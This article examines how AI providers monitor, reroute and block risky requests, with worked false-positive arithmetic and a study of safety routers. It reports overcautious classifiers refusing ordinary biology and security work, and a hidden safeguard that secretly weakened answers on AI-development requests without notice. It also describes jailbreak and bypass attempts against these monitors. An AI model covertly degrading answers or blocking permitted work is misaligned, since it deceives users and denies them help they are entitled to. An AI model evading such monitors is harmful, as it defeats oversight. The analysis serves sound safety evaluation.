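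By late April, Codex was showing users a notice when it rerouted a request, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a third-party blog post that summarises OpenAI's documentation. The monitor also continued to flag harmless requests. Vaughan lists complaints from people who were writing login code, rearranging a user interface or speeding up a machine learning model for a competition. The error rate cannot be worked out from these complaints, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests the monitor handled correctly.

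A notice of a switch doesn't include the reason for it. In the forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer of ordinary business software asked which prompt had triggered a warning and what to avoid in future. OpenAI has a reason to keep such details vague, because an attacker could use them to reword a request, but honest developers then have to guess what to avoid.

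### GPT-5.6 waits for a second check

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed what happens after a flag. In the larger versions, Sol and Terra, activation probes monitor the model's internal states as it writes. If the probes detect signs that harmful text may follow, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines it. If the reply passes, it continues. If not, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown."

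While waiting, the user may get an offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use these additional checks. OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models as part of this control. The user, who knows how urgent and difficult the task is, therefore decides whether to accept a weaker answer now or wait for a stronger one.

False alarms are less disruptive under this design. In February, a developer the monitor wrongly flagged could get an answer from a weaker model. If the second check is accurate, most such developers now get the answer they wanted after a delay.

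An attacker can also choose to retry with Luna. This option is safe only if Luna adds little to what the attacker could do anyway, or if other safeguards stop the request. OpenAI states that its usage policies and other safeguards still apply to Luna, but its help page for these checks gives no measure of Luna's hacking ability.

### What an account's history adds

OpenAI's threat analysis for GPT-5.3-Codex concluded that the most serious hacking is best judged as a campaign, not as separate actions. Counting an account's flags helps reveal a campaign. It can also cancel out random errors, because an honest user is unlikely to set off several false alarms by chance.

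Suppose a million people each send three requests, and 100 of these people are attackers. The detector flags 95% of the attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. If its errors are random, a user flagged three times in a row is almost certainly an attacker. But the complaints about Codex suggest that some kinds of work trigger the detector repeatedly. Suppose instead that 10,000 of the honest users write security-related code, and that the detector flags half of their requests but only 0.5% of other honest users' requests. The overall false positive rate is still about 1%.

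| | People | Three flags, if errors are random | Three flags, if errors follow the type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 86 | 86 |
| Honest developers of security-related code | 10,000 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Other honest users | 989,900 | 1 | 0 |
| Attackers' share of those flagged three times | | 99% | 6% |

In this example, a single flag is right about 1% of the time and the history is right 6% of the time, so the history helps but is far from conclusive. Almost all the people it wrongly identifies are developers of security-related code. To fix this, OpenAI could give the detector information that separates these developers from attackers, such as a verified identity, which would help much more than additional flags of the same kind.

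When OpenAI acts on an account's history, an error can also affect requests that the detector would never have flagged. Vaughan reports that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's Codex requests to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed. With GPT-5.6, if OpenAI's systems classify a high volume of an account's recent requests as risky, the additional checks can apply to every request the account sends to Sol or Terra. OpenAI designed the checks to apply across Codex and ChatGPT, so requests to debug a login page in one could slow down answers to unrelated questions in the other.

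Rerouting a request that is harmless in itself is hard to justify under the deferral rule from the theory. Even if the account belongs to an attacker, sending a question about cooking to a weaker model prevents no harm. Rerouting could be worthwhile when the request is one small part of an attack, but the system has no sure way to detect this. Mistakes do less harm with GPT-5.6, since most of the harmless requests are delayed rather than downgraded.

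OpenAI describes the account-level checks as temporary but gives no fixed duration, because new risky activity can extend them. Suppose they lasted a week and a single new flag renewed them. A developer who sent 200 harmless requests a week, with a false positive rate of 1%, would have a 13% chance of avoiding a flag that week. For someone whose ordinary work sets off the detector half the time, the checks would effectively never end.

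*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises user complaints that flags carried over into unrelated sessions and remained after users logged out, and that some flagged accounts could not complete the identity check meant to help them. These reports are second-hand, but OpenAI confirms that feedback on a mistaken flag does not immediately remove the account-level checks.

### The rules for GPT-6

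OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has a second, stricter built-in refusal policy for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. This policy rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. The risk signal now selects between two settings of one model, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model. A developer whom OpenAI wrongly places under the stricter policy loses help with security tasks but keeps Astra's full ability for everything else. However, a successful jailbreak gives the attacker access to the stronger model. OpenAI reports that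 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has kept the probes that pause a reply for a further check.

The answer a user gets now depends heavily on who they are. Trusted Access has one tier for defensive work, Daybreak Blue, and another for authorised attacks such as penetration testing, Daybreak Red. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Individual members need a hardware security key, which makes it harder for an attacker to take over a trusted account, and OpenAI can withdraw their approval if they no longer have one.

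Companies that use the models through OpenAI's API face suspension instead of rerouting. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access to a model if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one user's activity can cut off the whole organisation. The rules cover API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical. They list GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber but not GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has changed anything for that model.

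OpenAI's documentation gives no false positive or false negative rate for live traffic on any of these models. OpenAI says Astra's safety reasoner performs about as well as GPT-5.5's, but it tested the monitors on deliberately difficult cases, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex. It expects the checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic" on the API. Those requests could still be almost entirely false alarms, as in the earlier example.

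## Claude Fable 5's fallback to an Opus model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with model switching built in. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Opus model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic's own apps notify the user of the switch, whereas Codex did not when OpenAI began rerouting requests in February.

### One model under two names

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted organisations, at first mainly those that defend widely used software. Fable 5 is for everyone and has the full set of classifiers. At launch, flagged requests on three subjects went to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model:

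- cybersecurity, including writing code that exploits software flaws and carrying out other steps of an attack;
- biology and chemistry;
- distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the cybersecurity safeguard as a probe followed by a second classifier, a cascade modelled on Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks involving tool use because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

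Anthropic used the biology classifier to reroute most biology and chemistry requests, not just those about weapons. It had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced groups using the model for risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting a property of viruses used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. Separating dangerous research from ordinary research would have taken more time, so Anthropic released the model with the broad classifier.

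Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). In *fable5 classifier fpr*, seconds0 listed harmless questions from school and college science tests that were blocked, including one on how cells use the energy of electrons and one on which senses detect chemicals. These examples come from one person's test and don't show how common such errors were.

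Anthropic says it falls back instead of refusing because an answer from Opus 4.8 is much more useful than no answer. There is also a safety argument, because the misuse formula counts only the harm a model adds beyond what the sender could have done anyway. Anyone could already choose Opus 4.8 directly, so sending a flagged request there gives an attacker nothing new.

Opus 4.8 doesn't always start from nothing, though that argument assumes it does. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), if a classifier stops an answer partway through and the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the service keeps the text Fable has already written and Opus 4.8 continues from it. Opus 4.8 can also see Fable's earlier replies in the conversation. When a classifier acts later, Opus 4.8 therefore has more of the stronger model's work to build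 on.

### Apps switch models, but the API refuses

The web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switch flagged requests to Opus. The API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, instead returns a refusal and the category that triggered it. Developers who want an Opus answer have to ask for the fallback.

They have to do this on every request, because no setting covers a whole account. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave out the fallback. The same question about cell biology might therefore get an answer from Opus in Anthropic's app, an answer in one company's product, and an error in another's.

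Users of third-party products may also be unaware of the switch. If a classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, the API's stream begins with the Opus answer. The response data identifies the model, but users see this only if the developer displays it.

In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Changing back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results, stored memories and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model.

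Anthropic has also started charging for some blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. In June it did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before Fable wrote anything. By September, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, it was charging for those that triggered the classifiers for biology, distillation or AI development. Anthropic chose these categories because their false positive rates were the lowest, which implies that the cybersecurity classifier had a higher rate.

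### Why 5% of sessions is not 5% of requests

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, and it counts toward that figure if even one is flagged. Suppose there are 100 sessions of 20 requests each, and in five of them a classifier flags the eleventh request, so Opus answers that request and the nine after it. The safeguards have then triggered in 5% of sessions, but Opus has answered only 50 of the 2,000 requests, or 2.5%.

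| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a fallback | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Requests that triggered a switch | 5 of 2,000 | 0.25% |
| Answers written by Opus | 50 of 2,000 | 2.5% |

All three rates describe the same traffic. The share of requests that trigger a switch is the rate to compare with a false positive rate, and it is a twentieth of the share of sessions. Users can estimate how often they will get the model they selected from the share of answers.

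The session rate also depends on session length. If each request had an independent 0.25% chance of a flag, a session of 200 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one. Splitting work among several agents complicates the count further, because one session can then use both models at once. Bricken and colleagues note that only the agent whose request triggered the classifier moves to Opus, while the others stay on Fable.

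The session rate is also an average over all users, who differ widely in how often they see a fallback. A novelist might never see one, while a biology student in June would have seen them constantly. The rate also doesn't measure how many flags were correct.

### Which tests measured blocking and which measured fallback

When Anthropic tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, a flag generally stopped the model and no other model took over. Anthropic ran its broader tests of harmful requests with model switching on.

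| Test | After a flag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks in the launch announcement | Blocked | Fable made no progress |
| Automated attacker on short hacking tasks | Blocked, and the attacker could rewind and retry | Attacker completed 5% of tasks |
| Harmful prompts in 16 policy areas | Switched models | 96.94% harmless responses |
| Behavioural audit of Fable 5.1 | Switched models | Slightly worse behaviour on several measures |

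In the first test, nobody tried to evade the safeguards. In a related exercise on writing exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In an app, Fable would have done the work up to that point before Opus took over.

The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 with its refusals removed. It had up to 400 turns to get Fable through each task and could break the task into smaller pieces. It completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards. The 5% for Fable is a large improvement, but it covers only the part of the service that Fable handles. Anthropic had chosen tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that failures would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The fallback model can therefore do most of these tasks too. An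 attacker who accepts the switch to Opus 4.8 faces that model's defences, so the relevant figure is closer to 57%.

Human testers also attacked the block. Anthropic announced that outside participants had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. They made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar classifiers, but only 2,000 on Fable itself, in a private competition. Unlike real attackers, the participants could not use the API or rewind a conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single hacking questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack but could not reliably complete long tasks.

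The test using prompts in 16 policy areas was run with switching on. Fable gave harmless responses to 96.94% of the prompts through the API, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5 without safeguards and 97.46% for Opus 4.8. The margins of error for Fable and Mythos were about 0.2 points, so switching made no measurable difference. This is to be expected, because policy areas such as violence and child safety don't cause a switch.

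Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the most direct test of fallback. AI investigators scored the service's behaviour in about 720 scenarios. For comparison, they tested Mythos 5.1 with classifiers that could block an answer but not switch to another model. Switching made several scores slightly worse. Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models being less well aligned than Fable, but notes that they are also less able to help with anything dangerous. In the misuse formula, this means the fallback model complies more often but adds less harm each time, and at scores this low the audit mostly measured compliance.

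The comparison has two other weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers, so switching was not the only difference between the two systems. Blocking can end a conversation, which leaves a model fewer chances to misbehave, so some of the difference may come from letting the conversation continue.

Anthropic inferred rather than measured the effect of fallback on Fable's cybersecurity performance. The classifiers fired consistently across its hacking tests, so it concluded that Fable would perform nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on those tests. This conclusion is reasonable for users who don't try to hide what they are doing, but whether it holds for those who do depends on how well the classifiers resist evasion.

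### The safeguard that weakened answers without notice

Fable 5 had a fourth restricted subject at launch, the development of frontier AI models, but requests about it did not go to Opus. Anthropic feared that Fable would speed up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic planned to limit the model's effectiveness on such work. Anthropic could change the instructions the model received, shift its activations in a chosen direction, or add a small set of trained weights. Fable still answered these requests, but less well, and Anthropic did not notify the user.

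Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage that thezvi reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organisations had sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share, but the effect on them could still have been considerable.

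*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers protested within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

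*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended the hidden safeguard. The company argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must be robust against people probing for its limits. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. The trade-off is real, since a notice does give an attacker information.

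The weakness of this defence is that users can't detect a hidden safeguard's errors. An engineer whose harmless request visibly goes to Opus can rephrase it, complain or use another tool. If Fable had quietly weakened its answer, the same engineer might have deployed poor code or wrongly concluded that the model was bad at the task. A lack of complaints would not have shown that false positives were rare, because the people affected wouldn't have known. Even a few hidden errors also give every user in the field a reason to doubt the answers they receive.

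Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch, admitting it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card on 11 June to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model and began rolling out the change that week. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The visible fallback addresses the complaint about deception, but Anthropic still restricts outsiders' use of Fable for this work, which was Howard's objection. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

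### What a benchmark score counts

Even visible switching makes it hard to measure how good Fable 5 is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article from June 2026, describes how outside evaluators testing Fable often found that Opus 4.8 had answered some of the questions. They had to decide whether to count Opus's answers, count refusals as failures, or report the two models' results separately.

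| Test | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Correct answers from Fable or from Opus after a switch | 93.18% |
| GPQA Diamond | Correct answers from Fable, with refusals counted as wrong | 55.56% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks that Fable completed without switching | 22.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks that switched to Opus | 17.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | All tasks, whichever model did the work | 22.0% |

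Both scores come from the testing company Vals AI, which ran Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable ranked second with the fallback and 94th without it. The 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. They can't have stopped more than 44.4%, because Fable answered 55.56% correctly. Fable was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered.

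The score is 93.18% with fallback turned on and 55.56% if a developer forgets to turn it on. Neither figure measures how much science Fable knows, so a biologist or chemist choosing a model can't tell from them whether Fable's own answers would be better than those of Opus.

The effect almost disappears in tests of other kinds of work. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The low average fallback rate and the near-total refusals that Vals AI reported in biology and cybersecurity are both accurate.

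Agents' Last Exam tests long tasks that a model carries out with tools, and Fable's safeguards interrupted about 35% of them, sometimes partway through. The pass rate was lower on the interrupted tasks, probably because of the switch to a weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable did alone and 24.0% overall, so the interrupted tasks were no harder for it than the rest. Opus 4.8, running by itself, scored 15.8% on the tasks that Fable did alone.

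The figures for this test are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had 22.8%, the overall rate would be 21.0%, not the reported 22.0%. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks or defined the groups differently.

Scores measured with the safeguards on also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic can retune a classifier at any time. Retuning changes how often Opus answers, which changes the score even though Fable stays the same.

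### The suspension and the July return

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

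Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't predict how the classifier will handle others.

Anthropic also found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the tasks that the bypass had got Fable to do. On these tasks, the fallback model helps an attacker about as much as Fable does. If both models also comply equally often, the misuse formula gives the same expected harm for each, so rerouting has no direct benefit, however accurate the classifier is. Honest users still get worse help when a weaker model takes over their work.

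Other hacking tasks are different. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and the gap between them varied enormously.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and gain some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

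Switching a request for a Firefox exploit to Opus 4.8 removes most of the help, but switching a request to reproduce a known flaw removes very little. Axios reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is roughly true of the Firefox exploit but plainly false of reproducing a known flaw. A classifier that only recognises hacking as a topic treats both requests alike, although rerouting is much more useful for the Firefox exploit.

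Blocking low-risk tasks can still help indirectly if dangerous requests resemble them. With the numbers from the earlier misuse example, the stricter classifier would be worthwhile if more than one in 71 of the requests it newly flags were malicious and involved tasks where Fable is much more useful than Opus. Anthropic's reports don't include the data needed to check this.

Anthropic has proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks on four criteria, including how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can do. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on that criterion. Comparison with existing tools would also be a good way to decide which requests to reroute.

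### The safety margin

Anthropic defends such broad blocking by citing what it calls a *safety margin*. It deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, with dangerous requests scoring 0.9 and harmless debugging questions scoring up to 0.6. An operator who wanted few false alarms might set the threshold at 0.7. If an attacker found a phrasing that lowered every score by 0.3, dangerous requests would fall to 0.6 and get through. With the threshold at 0.5, they would still be flagged, and the phrasing would prevent a flag only for requests that originally scored between 0.5 and 0.8. However, the lower threshold would also send harmless debugging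 questions that score between 0.5 and 0.6 to Opus.

Anthropic put the jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category. They got only requests inside the margin past the classifier, and those were unlikely to be dangerous. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same tasks. A successful bypass of Fable's safeguards therefore isn't by itself evidence of a dangerous failure, although the US government considered one serious enough to restrict the model.

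A margin is useful only if the classifier's scores track how dangerous requests are. If an attacker can disguise a dangerous request well enough to score 0.1, no tolerable margin will catch it. If the classifier responds more to a topic than to the danger, widening the margin mostly catches more harmless requests on that topic. In June, a margin of this kind sent scientists' ordinary questions to Opus.

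### Fewer biology fallbacks from August

In August, Anthropic updated the classifier that triggers fallbacks on biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut these fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products in Anthropic's tests. Fable can now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians much more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model (Opus 5 as of August), so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable usable for professional biology research or drug development.

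The engineers rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Raising the threshold alone would have let through more requests of every kind, including dangerous ones. Better rules can let the classifier separate a question about vaccination from one about growing a pathogen, so false positives can fall without an equal rise in missed harmful requests.

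It is harder to establish whether the new classifier misses more harm than the old one. Anthropic checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is much less precise than a false negative rate. The 85% figure counts fallbacks, which would also drop if the classifier had become worse at detecting danger.

If the mix of requests in the test was typical, the reduction means that about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks from the launch version in June were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. This is a fair defence for programmers and lawyers, who got Fable sooner. Biologists got Opus, which they already had, so they were little worse off than they would have been with a delay.

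Dual-use research is hard for any classifier to judge, because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request from such a project might alarm even an expert. Training a classifier on more examples won't always settle these cases, so Anthropic verifies who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to models with looser biology safeguards.

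### Later Fable models and the Opus models' own fallbacks

Fable 5.1 followed in September with narrower cybersecurity restrictions. It may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have their software's source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The change fits earlier test results, in which Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws. Blocking that kind of work on Fable had therefore added little protection.

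Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has both a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A change of definition may partly explain this. In August, Anthropic counted very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. In September, it defined a false positive as a use the classifier is not intended to block, which could exclude everything the classifier blocks on purpose as a precaution. Some of the improvement is real, because Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding traffic than Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. It still blocked more than Opus 5 did, and Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine security work.

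By autumn 2026, the Opus models had their own fallbacks, which Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
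| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Which Opus model receives a request depends on the subject, because a model can be safe enough for one subject and too capable for another. Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 98% for Mythos 5.1. Sending hacking requests from Fable to Opus 5 would still have given attackers much of the help that the switch is supposed to remove. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 is not capable enough at long biology research projects to pose the same risk, so it can receive biology requests and give honest users better answers than Opus 4.8 would.

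Each time Anthropic improves its second-best model, it has to decide again whether that model can still receive the requests its best one isn't allowed to answer. Opus 5 was a suitable fallback for biology, but its successor, Opus 5.5, was capable enough that Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable's. For hacking, the fallback has stayed at Opus 4.8 while the models above it have improved, so an honest security researcher now loses more from a false alarm than before.

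Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps the division between Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes. A hospital laboratory or security firm that passes the checks can use Mythos for work that would otherwise go to Opus, a weaker model.

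## A test of safety routers against the best single model

Using a service's safest model for every request is a simpler way to reduce harmful answers than routing. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested whether a router that picks a model for each request does better.

Safety routers are rarely compared with the best single model. The only example of safety-aware routing in the survey section of *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) is SafeRoute, which chooses a safety classifier but not the model that answers. Bhatti and Vaddina wanted to redo the comparison using published tests of safety routing, but found none that included the result for every request. They built their own routers from public test results instead.

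### The requests, the models and the router

The main data come from HELM Safety, a public collection of results from 44 models that answered the same 393 harmful requests. The requests fall into seven categories, including copyright. Two language models had judged each answer, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. A model's harm rate is the share of requests it answered harmfully. The safest model had a harm rate of 3.3%, while picking a model at random for each request gave about 34%.

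Because every model had answered every request, the researchers could work out any router's harm rate by looking up the answers of the models it chose. They tested 200 random pools of two models, 200 of three and 200 of five, as well as the full pool of 44.

In principle, choosing a model for each request could reduce harmful answers substantially. Across pools of two models, the safer model's harm rate averaged 21.6%. A perfect router, which picks a harmless answer whenever either model gave one, would have averaged 15.7%. With all 44 models to choose from, it would have returned no harmful answers.

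The real router used only the text of the request. For each model in the pool, a simple statistical classifier predicted the chance of a harmful answer from the words and word pairs in the request, and the router chose the model with the lowest prediction. Bhatti and Vaddina sorted the seven categories into five groups. They trained the router on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group, so each test used only categories missing from that round's training data.

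### Choosing the fixed model with and without hindsight

The router's result depends on which fixed model it is compared with. Suppose an operator tests two models on requests about weapons and fraud, but after launch people start asking for help with harassment.

| | Harm rate on weapons and fraud | Harm rate on harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 15% | 12% |

The operator would choose Model A and get a harm rate of 30% on the new requests. A researcher who already has the harassment results can choose Model B and get 12%. A router that sends a random half of the harassment requests to each model would get 21%, which is 9 percentage points worse than the model chosen with hindsight and 9 points better than the model the operator would have used.

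Bhatti and Vaddina compared their router with both kinds of fixed model on the same test requests.

| Models in the pool | Fixed model chosen with hindsight | Fixed model chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

In pools of two models, the router is 0.7 points better than the single model chosen on training data. It is 3.6 points worse than the single model chosen with hindsight, but an operator could not make that choice in advance.

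The hindsight column is also a stricter comparison than it looks, because Bhatti and Vaddina picked its model separately for each of the five test groups. In the full pool, every group had some model that gave no harmful answers, but no model did so in all five groups, so no single model achieved the column's 0.0%. The researchers also tried choosing the hindsight model once for all 393 requests. In pools of two, a router that always followed its predictions was then only 0.8 points worse than the hindsight model.

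The 0.7-point gain is an average, and the median difference between the router and the model chosen on training data is exactly zero. In a second run with 150 pools of two models, the router sent every test request to that model in 91.5% of cases. The router had a lower harm rate in 6.9% of cases and a higher one in about 1.4%, so the average gain came entirely from a few large differences.

### Why the tuned router settles on one model

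The router has a setting, λ, that controls how much attention it pays to the individual request. It gives each model the score

λ × predicted harm on this request + (1 − λ) × the model's average predicted harm,

and chooses the lowest. Suppose Model A has an average predicted harm of 0.20 and Model B has 0.26, but on one request the predictions are 0.40 for A and 0.25 for B. With λ = 1, the request goes to B. With λ = 0.2, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.258, so the request goes to A. With λ = 0, every request goes to A, and the router has become a fixed model.

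Bhatti and Vaddina set λ to the value that worked best on the training data. In pools of two, this was zero for four of the five test groups and 0.2 for the fifth. In larger pools, it was always zero.

Most of the router's gain therefore comes from how it picks a single model, not from routing. At λ = 0 the router picks one model by average *predicted* harm, whereas the ordinary method picks one by average *measured* harm, and they sometimes pick different models. This difference accounts for 98% of the gain in pools of two and all of it in larger pools. The remaining 2% amounts to about one fewer harmful answer per 8,000 requests.

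Tuning pushes λ to zero because the predictions for individual requests are weak, with an average AUROC of 0.65. Bhatti and Vaddina gave routers artificial predictions of known accuracy and estimated that a router with λ = 1 needs an AUROC of about 0.79 in a pool of two models, and about 0.68 in the pool of 44, to match the model chosen on training data. Below these levels, following the predictions moves too many requests from a safer model to a riskier one, so ignoring them is better. The collapse onto one model is therefore the result of proper tuning here, although other researchers have described it as a fault in routers.

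A better text model might change this, but the evidence is thin. When the researchers replaced word counts with the output of an 8-billion-parameter language model, AUROC rose to 0.69, just above the level needed in the full pool. Running that model on each request would add only about 1.2% to the cost of the cheapest model's answers. However, the researchers did not build a router that used its output, and AUROC alone is not enough to predict how well one would do. In pools of three models, routers using artificial predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 ranged from 1 point better to 5.5 points worse than the hindsight model, depending on how widely the scores of harmful and harmless answers were spread.

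The collapse also depends partly on the researchers' choice to use one λ for all pools of the same size in a test group. When they let λ vary from pool to pool, the router occasionally used more than one model and harm fell slightly.

### Familiar attacks and new ones

Bhatti and Vaddina then repeated the test with a random split, so that the training data included requests from every category.

| Pools of two models | Familiar categories | New categories |
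|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the predictions | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Router compared with the hindsight model | 2.4 points better | 3.6 points worse |
| Router compared with the model chosen on training data | 2.7 points better | 0.7 points better |
| Pools in which the router used both models | At least 59% | 0.5% |

On request categories that were in its training data, the router beat even the best single model chosen in hindsight, on average at every pool size, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. If one model handles copyright requests badly, for example, the router can learn to recognise those requests and send them to another model, but it can't learn this for a category missing from its training data.

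Hindsight is also much more valuable when the categories are new. With new categories and pools of two, the model chosen on training data was the wrong one 21% of the time, and each wrong choice lost 20 points on average, for an expected loss of about 4.2 points. With familiar categories, the choice was wrong 6% of the time and lost 4 points, for an expected loss of about 0.2.

Bhatti and Vaddina give a formula that separates two sources of the advantage. Someone choosing with hindsight avoids picking the wrong model and also benefits from luck, because the model that looks best on a small test is partly the one that happened to do well on it. With *k* models and *n* test requests, the part due to luck is on average at most

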